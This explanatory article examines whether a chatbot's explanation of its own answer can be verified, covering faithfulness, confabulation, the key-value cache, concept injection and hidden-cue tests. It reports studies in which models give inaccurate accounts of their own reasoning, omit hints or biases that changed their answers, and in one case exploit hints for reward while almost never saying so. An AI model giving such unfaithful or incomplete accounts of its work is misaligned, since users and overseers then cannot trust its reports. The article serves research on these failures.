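# Can a chatbot's explanation of its own answer be verified?

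## What would it mean to verify a chatbot's account of its own answer?

A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer or took an action. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a user who asks one "why?" nearly always gets a fluent, reasonable reply. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) counts several other forms of self-explanation, such as a list of the input words that mattered most or a statement of what would have changed the answer. It also includes the reasoning trace, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers.

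The evidence on whether such accounts are true is mixed. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a misleading hint to a set of questions. The hint changed many answers, but the explanations seldom mentioned it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's explanations help an observer predict its other answers. Both findings can hold at once, but to see how, we need to be clear about what "true" means for an explanation.

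Suppose a user pastes two résumés into a chatbot, A's first and B's second, and writes, "I'm leaning towards A, but which would you hire?" The chatbot picks A. When asked why, it says that A has more experience. That may be the reason, but A's name, the order of the résumés or the user's stated preference could also have influenced the choice, and the chatbot mentions none of them.

These rival causes are plausible. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models pairs of résumés in both orders, and all four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of the models picked it less than half the time when it came first. In that set-up, A's position would have counted against A. But Eftekharizadeh reports a standing preference for early options on multiple-choice questions, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the task.

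The evidence on names is more mixed. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had models estimate salaries for identical work histories. A male name, honorific and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played a senior HR expert. Roy and colleagues compared groups of Indian surnames and found no significant overall effect.

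### How a model writes its answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the conversation so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer updates each token's list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. If anything in the model amounts to "weighing A's experience", it is a pattern in the activations, which the user does not see.

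The last layer yields a probability for every token the model could write next. For example, "A" might get 70 percent and "B" 30 percent. Sampling then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next token. The same question can therefore get the answer A one time and B another.

The model generates its explanation in the same way. When the user asks why, the model runs again on the conversation, which now includes the answer "A". Eftekharizadeh points out that this new calculation is not guaranteed to involve whatever caused the choice.

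### What "because A has more experience" claims

The chatbot's short reply contains three claims. The first is that A has more experience, which the user can check in the résumés. The second is that more experience is a good reason to prefer A. This is a justification, meaning a reason for thinking the answer right. A person can judge it without knowing how the chatbot produced the answer, and a user who knows the job is well placed to do so. The third is that A's experience *caused* the chatbot to pick A. This claim is the hard one to verify because it is about what happened in a computation, and neither the résumés nor knowledge of the job can settle it.

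Some of these claims can easily be true while others are false. If the chatbot misread a date and credited A with ten years of experience instead of two, "A has more experience" may be false and still be the reason the chatbot picked A. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a wrong answer can come with an accurate account of the reasoning behind it, and a convincing account can miss what influenced the answer. Or suppose A does have more experience and experience does matter for the job, but the chatbot picked A because of the order of the résumés. Then the causal claim is false, even though everything the user can look up or judge is correct.

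*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's maker Anthropic, reports a real case of this kind. The company's researchers traced the activations of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, one computing the rough size of the sum and another its exact last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn in school, carrying the 1. That method does give 95, so the reply is a sound justification of the answer, but it doesn't describe how the model reached it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning from the researcher Camburu against confusing an accurate description of a model's decision with a good argument for the answer.

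A causal claim can also be true but incomplete. Perhaps the chatbot would have picked B if A had been less experienced, or if A had been listed second. A reply that mentions only A's experience then gives a real cause but leaves out another. How much the omission matters depends on who is asking. An employer worried about discrimination would care a great deal if the missing cause were A's name.

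### Plausible, faithful, grounded

Much later work uses the terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness" as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define them in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what determined the model's answer. The explanation "A has more experience" is plausible whatever happened inside the model. "I picked A because A came first" would strike most people as absurd, but it could be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation only approximates the process it describes.

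A reader cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings can only measure plausibility, because someone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model had to label the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" as plausible or implausible. It chose option B, and it chose B again when the labels were swapped. The first time, it explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player of Silva's skill could well take one. The second time, it explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take them, not midfielders like Silva. Either explanation might be convincing on its own, at least to a reader who does not follow football, but together they suggest that the option's letter or position influenced the answer more than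 the reasoning about football did.

Showing that an explanation helps users make better decisions doesn't prove that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the explanations with real words more convincing and would do better with the system's help, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided.

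A self-report can be accurate without being grounded. It is grounded if the state it describes causes it, so that a different state would have led to a different report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to write that, without inspecting its own architecture. The same can happen in the hiring case. Suppose experience did decide the choice, but the chatbot would have cited experience anyway, because people who explain hiring decisions usually do. The explanation is faithful on this occasion, but it would have read the same if A's name had decided the choice, so the user can't tell from it which one did.

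Confabulation is a sincere-sounding account made up to fit the facts, without access to the real cause. The term comes from neuropsychology. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with certain brain lesions who give confident, coherent but false reasons for their behaviour. They believe these reasons, so they are not lying. The paper also cites a 1977 study in which Nisbett and Wilson found healthy people doing something similar when they explained their preferences.

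A comment under the LessWrong post *AI chatbots don't know why they did it* describes a clear case, a patient whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected to treat epilepsy. Experimenters showed a snowy field to the right hemisphere and a chicken claw to the left. The patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, then picked out a picture of a shovel. Speech depends mostly on the left hemisphere, which had not seen the snow, so the patient explained the choice by saying that a shovel is for cleaning out the chicken coop. It is doubtful whether a language model can be sincere, but it can produce text that fits the visible facts without access to the cause of its answer, and that text may be right by luck.

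Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean different things, which makes their results easy to misread. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour. They trained models to choose products on behalf of fictional characters and worked out, from many choices, how much weight a model gave to attributes such as price and noise. Then they asked the model to state the weights, and measured faithfulness as the correlation between the two sets. They separately call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes, and they reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded. Mayne and colleagues instead call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will answer related questions.

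An explanation could score well on either of these measures even if the cause of the choice had no part in producing the explanation. The unqualified term *faithfulness* is best kept for Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, which is what the user means by asking "why?" It is also the hardest to measure. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly from its answers, so researchers use proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Many of them effectively measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another, a criticism that Parcalabescu and Frank made and *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) repeats.

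Any of these checks must at least be able to refute the explanation as well as support it, a condition set out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). In the hiring case, that means finding a test whose result would differ if the order of the résumés, rather than A's experience, had determined the choice.

### One decision and many

The obvious test is to ask again with the résumés in the other order. A switch to B would suggest that the order mattered, but because sampling is random, the chatbot might have picked B this time even if nothing had changed. A proper test therefore runs each version many times and compares the rates. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes automated experiments of this kind, which edit the prompt, run the model again and measure the change in how often a behaviour occurs. Such a test measures a tendency across many runs, while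 the user asked about one particular choice.

Statisticians know this gap from medicine and law. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) separates the "effects of causes" from the "causes of effects". Whether aspirin will help Ann's headache is a question about the effects of a cause, and trials can answer it. If Ann has already taken aspirin and felt better, whether the aspirin was responsible is a question about the cause of an effect, and trials bear on it only indirectly. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) argues that even the best possible evidence about a treatment's effects generally does not determine the probability that the treatment caused one person's outcome.

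The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot picks A in 70 of 100 reruns when A comes first, and in 40 of 100 when B comes first. Order matters on average, but how likely is it that order decided the one answer the user got?

The randomness in sampling is like the roll of a hundred-sided die, where each number determines the answer the chatbot would give under either order. With A first, 70 of the numbers give A. With B first, only 40 do, so at least 30 of the 70 must switch to B. At most 60 can switch, because only 60 numbers give B in that order. If the chatbot answered A with A first, the chance that the order made the difference is therefore between 30/70 and 60/70, or 43 to 86 percent, and more reruns of the same kind will not narrow that range. The chance would be exactly 43 percent if moving A down the page never turned a B into an A. Statisticians call this assumption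 monotonicity. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) treats it as something to establish before reading a probability of causation off the rates, and these reruns cannot establish it.

How much this matters depends on how often A wins in each position. If A won 98 times in 100 when first and twice in 100 when second, at least 96 of the 98 wins would have become losses with the order reversed, so the tendency almost settles the single case. Equal rates would not show that order had no effect. If A won 70 times in 100 in either position, up to 30 of the 70 wins could still have become losses with the order reversed, because an equal number of losses becoming wins would keep the rates the same.

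Someone who had kept the random numbers used to generate an answer could replay them with a changed prompt and get a definite answer about what the model would have written. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) demonstrates this method. The result depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens, so two samplers with identical probabilities can give different results. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) starts with a finished text and infers random draws that could have produced it. Chatbot users typically have neither the draws nor the probabilities.

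Developers can also set the randomness to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. One rerun per change should then be enough, although answers may still vary between calls. Roy and colleagues used that setting and still ran every résumé 20 times to allow for such variation.

A user can take "because A has more experience" to mean that the chatbot generally favours experience, and reruns can test that claim. Freedman and Toni (2026) compared models' explanations with their general habits in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. The models chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each with four graded attributes, and named the attribute that had mattered most. From a separate batch of choices, Freedman and Toni estimated how heavily each model weighed each attribute. The estimates predicted 80 percent of the new choices, but the attribute they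 identified as most important matched the one the model named only 61 percent of the time. The other 39 percent of explanations were not necessarily false, because Freedman and Toni treat their estimates as a reconstruction of behaviour and not as the truth about any one choice. In some of those cases, the model may have chosen for a reason that was not its usual one.

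## What does the model have to go on when it explains an earlier answer?

If a model picks A for a reason other than its usual one, its general habits won't reveal that reason. To explain the choice accurately, the model would need some trace of the original computation. Whether a trace survives depends on what the model receives when the user asks why.

Suppose the user of the hiring chatbot reads the answer "A" and types, "Why did you say that?" The chat software combines the conversation into one text containing any standing instructions from the developer, the two résumés, the user's remark about leaning towards A, the answer "A" and the new question. The model continues this text just as it would if the user had asked for interview questions.

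The text already contains "A", so the model can easily continue it by finding something in the résumés that supports A. It could find the same support if a person had typed the "A".

### Does anything survive besides the text?

A common argument is that a chatbot's explanation of an earlier answer can't be verified because the chatbot has no short-term memory, so the software has to send the earlier conversation back with every message. That conversation contains what the chatbot wrote, but not how it decided to write it. The chatbot therefore makes up the kind of justification people give, because it learned from human writing, and any match with the earlier process is a coincidence. On this view, the chatbot should reply that it doesn't remember how it decided, and perhaps offer a possible reason labelled as a guess. Reasoning written before an answer is a more credible explanation of it,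 because the model can use that text to reach the answer.

One reply is that the earlier activations aren't lost. When the model processes the conversation again, it recomputes them, and they can influence the explanation. Sceptics answer that the model may interpret the earlier text differently now that the conversation continues past the answer. They add that replaying the original choice would take nearly all of the model's layers and leave almost none for turning the result into an explanation. Who is right depends on how information gets from earlier tokens to later ones.

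At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token at that layer, it computes a third list, a query, and compares it with the earlier tokens' keys. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value goes into the later token's activations. Apart from the written text, this is the only way an earlier token can affect a later one.

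A token's keys and values never depend on anything that comes after it, so the software can compute them once and keep them in a key-value cache for the rest of the conversation. If the software discards the cache, the model can rebuild it from the text. As the blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers*, the computation is the same either way. In a LessWrong post, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues conclude that language models are "stateful within a conversation", contrary to a common belief.

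So the argument from memory wrongly assumes that the model has only the words it wrote to go on. The sceptics' point about reinterpretation also fails, at least as long as the software leaves the earlier text unchanged. The question "why?" can't change the activations on the résumés, because later tokens don't influence earlier ones.

Their point about layers is much stronger. nostalgebraist shows that each layer can read only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens. Suppose a preference for A forms 80 percent of the way up the stack. When the model writes its explanation, it can read that preference only after reaching the same depth, which leaves a fifth of its layers to put the preference into words. Results from lower layers are available sooner, but the model has done less processing to produce them.

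Information can move up through a model's layers and forward to later tokens, but never back down to earlier layers. A result from a late layer can reach the early layers only through the text, because each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer. In principle, a model that can write a paragraph therefore has more opportunity to use such a result than one that must reply in a single word.

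Some of the earlier computation never enters the cache, including the queries and the scores for how closely each query matched each key. If the model chose A because it drew more heavily on whichever résumé came first, the cache would contain some effects of that imbalance but no record of it. The cache also lacks the final probabilities, such as 70 percent for A, because the model computes them after storing its last keys and values. The upper layers may hold something close to them.

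### Why access doesn't guarantee an accurate report

Information from earlier in a model's computation can reach later points by many routes. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a model a document that counts them. If one point is *n* tokens later and *m* layers higher than another, there are C(*m* + *n*, *n*) routes between them, which is the number of ways to arrange *m* steps up and *n* steps forward. For ten of each, that makes 184,756 routes. But these are only possible connections, and the model must also have learned to send the right information along them and to use it when someone asks for a reason.

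Ordinary training gives a model little direct incentive to explain its answers accurately. The model first learns to predict text, where the explanations are mostly written by people explaining themselves. Later, developers reward replies that people or automated graders prefer. A grader who sees only the conversation can't distinguish the real cause of a choice from a plausible but false one, so both explanations may earn the same reward.

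Even full access to the cache would not let a model explain its choice from memory alone. The claim that A won because of experience implies something about what would have happened if A had been less experienced, and the cache records only what did happen. The model would still have to predict what it would have done with different résumés, or with the same ones in the other order, though it might be good at that.

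Only experiments can show whether models use the stored information at all. A model can often answer correctly about itself by rereading the conversation, as any outsider could, so a good test must change the earlier activations and leave the text unchanged.

### Putting a word in the model's mouth

Lindsey did this with a technique called concept injection. He first found a pattern of activations that represents a known concept. For "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a list of numbers that represents bread. Adding it to the model's activations during another task makes bread more prominent in the computation, without the word appearing in the text. Since the researcher knows what was added and where, any consistent change in the model's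 reports must be due to the injection.

In one experiment, Lindsey asked Claude models to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in the answer with a random word such as "bread", as if the model had written it, a technique developers call a prefill. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident, which was correct.

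A model could reach that verdict from the text alone, by inferring that bread is unrelated to the sentence, or it could use its earlier activations, which contain a prediction of what it was about to say. To find out which, Lindsey repeated the experiment with the same text but injected the concept of bread into the activations before the prefilled word. The model now described "bread" as intentional. Across 50 sentence-word pairs, such injections made models less likely to describe the word as unintentional, with the largest effect in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025.

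The effect depended on Lindsey injecting the concept of bread before the word appeared. Injecting it during the follow-up question instead had no similar effect. This is good evidence that these models check their earlier activations when they judge whether an answer was their own.

The same experiment shows that this may help little with "why?". After accepting the word, the model explained how bread had come to mind, but the explanation was a confabulation, because the real cause was the injection. In one of Lindsey's two examples, the model backed away from its story as too strange, while in the other it stood by a more plausible one. So a single reply can combine a claim that depends on the earlier activations ("I meant to say that") with a reason that doesn't. In the hiring case, a model might be able to tell that "A" was its own choice and still invent the reason for it.

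Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable and depend heavily on context. The injection also creates a situation that never occurs in training. The layer that worked best in this experiment, slightly over halfway through the model, differed from the one that worked best when Lindsey asked models to notice injected concepts. This difference suggests that models have several narrow mechanisms, each useful for a particular task, rather than a general ability to look back on earlier processing.

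### A trace that exists only in the cache

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues separated the cache from the text even more cleanly. They mainly tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model that anyone can download and inspect. They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first user message and a fixed reply, and cached the resulting keys and values. Then they switched the injection off and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The words of the conversation were the same with and without the injection, so the model could detect it only through the cache.

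They measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" instead of collecting written answers. At first, the probability was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. They then added a document that explains how information travels through the cache and quotes Lindsey's abstract. This raised the probability of "yes" after an injection to 39.9 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8 percent.

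In *Latent Introspection*, the model did about as well when the researchers falsely told it that they had retrained its weights as when they described the mechanism accurately. It did best when they only asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without naming any mechanism. These results don't support an earlier abstract of the paper, which said the model needed an accurate description of the mechanism. The researchers scored each prompt by averaging the detection rate and the correct-rejection rate, so guessing would give 50 percent. The vague question scored between 68 and 84 percent, and scored highest when they paired it with meaningless filler text.

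The document did not help every model. A larger Qwen model scored 89 percent with it, but it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 75 to 38 percent, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers also used a method called the logit lens to see where the signal appears. It converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 and peaked near layer 60, where it approached 100 percent under the best conditions. It then fell sharply in the final two or three layers. The model could therefore contain strong evidence of the injection and still answer "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that models may learn to deny unusual abilities, from human text or later training, or may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. They did not test these explanations.

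It is unclear whether the injection simply made the model more inclined to say yes. Answers to obvious questions barely changed, and injecting random noise of the same strength also had little effect. But answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 26 percentage points. With some prompts, they shifted more than answers to the question about injected thoughts. Part of the effect may therefore be a general disturbance of uncertain answers. Whether models can also name the injected concept is a separate question, and success at that would be harder to attribute to such a disturbance.

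Together, the two experiments refute the claim that a model has only its own words to go on, but they are much weaker evidence that everyday self-explanations draw on anything else. An injected concept is a strong, artificial signal with a single meaning, whereas a preference for whichever résumé comes first may be faint and spread over many layers, and perhaps no pattern in the activations represents "the order mattered". Neither experiment tested whether a model could report a cause of that kind.

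### Reasoning that disappears between turns

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer. If the chatbot compared A and B in that trace, it would be an obvious place to look for the reason. But the software may remove the trace before the user's next message, and the user may never see it. Developers' documentation from late 2026 describes several ways of handling the trace. The table draws on documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and *Thought Signatures*, DeepSeek's *thinking mode* and Moonshot AI's guide to its Kimi models.

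| Developer | Can the model use its earlier reasoning in the next turn? | What can the app show the user? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By default, GPT-5.6 models can and earlier ones cannot | A summary, if the app requests it |
| Anthropic | Yes for Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and all Fable and Mythos models; no for older ones | A summary, if the app requests it on newer models |
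| Google | Yes, if the app sends back an encrypted record of it | A summary, if the app requests it |
| DeepSeek | Only if the request gives the model tools to use | The full text |
| Moonshot AI | Yes for Kimi K3, if the app sends it back | The full text |

These rules apply to companies that build apps on the models. In its own apps, a model's developer decides what to send back and what to display, so a user can't assume the defaults in the table apply.

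Removing the trace deletes both its text and the activations on it, possibly including those on the last token before "A", where the choice took its final form. It also changes the activations on the answer, because recomputed activations match the original ones only if the text before them is the same, and the answer now comes right after the user's request. The activations on the résumés can stay the same, because the résumés come before the trace. But the model has to explain the answer without the text it used to reach it.

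If the software keeps the trace, the model can reread it when the user asks why. This is better than having only the answer, although the model is consulting a document rather than introspecting. Rereading the trace also helps only to the extent that the trace is faithful.

The user usually has less evidence than the model. Anthropic never shows users the full reasoning trace of a Claude model, and a different model writes the summary they see. The Claude model that did the reasoning doesn't receive this summary, so if a user pastes a line from it into the chat and asks what it meant, the model has to interpret a sentence it didn't write. Asking for the reasoning directly may not work either, because several recent Claude models might refuse to set out their internal reasoning in the reply.

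There are commercial and safety reasons for the secrecy. Anthropic explains in its help article *Preserved thinking* that rivals could use the reasoning to train their own models, copying Claude's abilities without its safeguards. So a chatbot may be able to see a record of its reasoning but not be allowed to show it to the user.

### Causes outside the conversation

Even a complete conversation with its full reasoning trace leaves out some of what determined the answer, such as the random draw. If the model gave A a probability of 52 percent and B 48 percent, luck is much of the reason it answered A rather than B. The random number isn't in the text or the activations. The text also doesn't show how close the choice was, because "A" looks the same whether it won narrowly or easily. At best, the model could detect from its upper layers that the choice was close. A reply such as "it was nearly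 a toss-up" would then be more faithful than any list of A's strengths.

If a model favours early options, it does so because of how training adjusted its weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it processes any text. Training doesn't leave the model a record of which examples produced which habit, so it can't look up where a preference came from. It may be able to repeat what its developer has published about it, or what researchers have found about similar models. It may also have learned to describe some of its own tendencies.

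The software around the model can also change what the model has to go on. In a long conversation, an app may replace older messages with a summary to save space. The chatbot could then be explaining a choice between two résumés it can no longer read, working only from a few sentences about them. Editing the standing instructions also matters. They come at the start, so an edit changes what every later activation is based on.

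The model that explains an answer may not be the one that gave it. According to Anthropic's developer page on *Preserved thinking*, an app's routing software can switch models mid-conversation, and a backup model can take over when the first one refuses a request. A model from another company can also take a turn. If the new model can't read the old one's reasoning, the software drops that reasoning and the request goes through without an error.

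After such a switch, the new model can't use the original activations, because the keys and values were computed with different weights. It builds its own activations from the text, as it would for a conversation it took no part in. If the user now asks why the chatbot chose A, the reply may still begin with "I chose A because", although a different model made the choice. In that case the memory argument is right that the model has only the text to go on.

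## How often do explanations leave out what changed the answer?

A model explaining its own answer could in principle draw on what remains of the original computation. To test whether explanations name the causes of answers, researchers mostly change something in the input, confirm that the answer changes with it, and check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example similar to the hiring case. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man, intelligent and compassionate, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 runs, the model picked the woman 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it picked the 54-year-old, now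 described as a woman, 70 percent of the time. If age and skills had decided the choice, the 26-year-old should have stayed ahead.

In both versions, the explanations cited traits and skills in more than 80 percent of runs and age in more than 60 percent, but never mentioned gender. The stated reasons changed with the answer. One explanation for choosing the younger applicant stressed problem-solving, while one for choosing the older applicant stressed age and experience. An employer who saw only one of these replies would have no reason to be suspicious.

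### Explanations given with or after the answer

Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a general measure. A second model lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers then estimate two numbers for each concept.

The first is the concept's causal effect, how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes. They measure the shift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over the possible answers of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*), where *p* is an answer's probability before the change and *q* its probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if nothing shifts. In the nursing example, swapping the genders raised the older applicant's chances from 26 to 70 percent, so the effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. If a concept has several alternative values, they average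 the divergence over those values.

The second number is how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, which was zero for gender. The model's score on a question is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in that question. A score of 1 means the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and a negative score means they tend to mention the ones that matter least.

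The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions about social stereotypes, with 50 replies to each version of a question. The models gave their answers and explanations in the same reply. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 on these questions and 0.50 on 30 medical exam questions, GPT-4o scored 0.56 and 0.34, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62 and 0.30. So the explanations tracked the causes of the answers to some extent. The uncertainty is too large to rank the models, since the 90 percent interval for GPT-4o's score on the stereotype questions runs from 0.24 to 0.86.

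In one question Matton and colleagues tested, a rich man and a low-income man were helping with a bake sale, and the models had to say which was "generally incompetent". All three models nearly always replied that this was undetermined, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models frequently picked the man who had asked for help with measurements. The question was just as ambiguous without that information, so ambiguity can't be the whole reason they had declined to choose. The researchers suggest that safety training makes models cautious when a question mentions social identity. That caution may be welcome, but the models' explanations didn't mention it.

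The omission is more worrying in a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on the treatment Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth as much effect. A doctor who used the explanation to decide which facts to double-check would have checked her vital signs instead of her mental state.

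Another approach is to ask the model which words mattered. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a model labels a film review as positive or negative and then names the phrase that influenced it most. For one lukewarm review, Llama 3 8B named "Alas, these are only hints." To check such claims, the researchers hid the words of a text a fifth at a time. If the model has ranked the words correctly, the label should change sooner when the most important words are hidden first than when the least important are.

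*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to models with up to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The words the models named largely matched the ones people would pick, but did not fully or accurately reflect how the models reached their decisions. The researchers describe these explanations as a "guess" based on training data. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanations are more plausible than faithful.

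### Asking what would have changed the answer

A model can also explain its answer with a counterfactual, such as "I would have picked B if A had only two years of experience." Anyone can test this kind of explanation by making the change it describes and asking again in a new chat.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, designed tasks that let them check exactly every claim a model made about what would change its answer. In one task, a model had to say whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. There were only 1,600 possible houses, so the researchers asked about all of them and mapped where the model's answer changed. They did the same for income, predicted from age and education, and for heart disease. Then they asked each of seven models to edit each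 case so that its own prediction would change.

The edits nearly always worked, but they were far too large. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46 percent of the time, with the maximum number of every kind of room. The model would classify such a house as expensive, but this doesn't show the owner of a three-bedroom house what held the estimate down. Across all models and tasks, only 3 percent of the edits were the smallest that would have worked.

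When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the models often made edits that were too small. On the income task, the average share of edits that changed the prediction fell from 97 to 36 percent. Most of these explanations were therefore false, because the edit that was supposed to change the model's answer didn't change it. The share of edits that were the smallest that would work rose to only 15 percent.

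The researchers found that neither randomness nor arithmetic was the main cause of the failures. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91 percent of its failed edits failed under every wording. On arithmetic, o3 never made a mistake when it had to pick the closest of four houses. Thirty reasoning traces from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 suggested another possible cause. The model compared the sizes of possible edits correctly, but it reasoned as if some other system would make the prediction, without working out what its own answer would be. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21 to 23 percent.

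Larger models may be better at editing a text to change their own answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to change their own classifications. The share of edits that succeeded rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This weakens the earlier finding of no clear link between general ability and success, but the test was also easier. An edit only had to change the answer and stay fairly close to the original text, and the smallest edit that would have succeeded was unknown.

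A successful flip also doesn't show that the model has found the original cause. Adding "I hated every minute" to a favourable review will probably turn the label negative, whatever made it positive before. Explanations can also look better while doing the task less well. When Kalyvas and colleagues told models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits were smaller and closer to the passages people had marked as important, but they flipped fewer answers. Models did best in 12 of 20 comparisons when they made the edit in the same conversation as the original classification.

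In practice, the most reliable remedy is to test the explanation. Randl and colleagues (2025) recommend generating several counterfactuals with the randomness turned up and keeping those that change the answer. These are trustworthy claims about the model's behaviour because they have been tested.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

All these experiments infer causes from changes in the answer. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they could compare its explanation with at least part of the computation itself. The model's explanation described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

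The activations showed two parallel paths instead. The path for rough size added "something near 36" to "something near 60" and got a total near 92. The path for the last digit looked up a stored result, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The researchers traced the answer in the same conversation in which the model described carrying the 1, so the mismatch doesn't come from comparing two different occasions.

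The explanation is partly right, since the last digits, 6 and 9, did produce the 5. But the tracing found no carrying and no separate sum of the tens, and the explanation omits the rough estimate. Unlike the hiring model's explanation, which leaves out a cause, it describes a different procedure from the one the tracing found.

Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned the two skills differently. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying. But it had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such guidance, and ended up with whatever methods worked during training. If that is right, the model would probably describe carrying whichever method it had used, so its description is not grounded in the method itself.

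This is one example from one small model. According to Anthropic, the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. It could have missed a carrying step, but the two paths it found account for the answer without one.

### Reasoning written before the answer

There is more reason to hope that reasoning is faithful when it comes before the answer, because an explanation that comes afterwards can't have caused it. The standard check is the hidden-cue test, in which researchers add a hint to the question and see whether the reasoning mentions it.

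The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or an answer credited to an authority. These features swayed the models' answers on a range of difficult tasks, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. In another task, described by Matton and colleagues, Turpin's team took ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence that could count against either. A model with a social bias could then give that evidence as its reason.

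Those models reasoned step by step because the prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained specifically to reason at length, planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. By Young's account, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length does not show that it is complete. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

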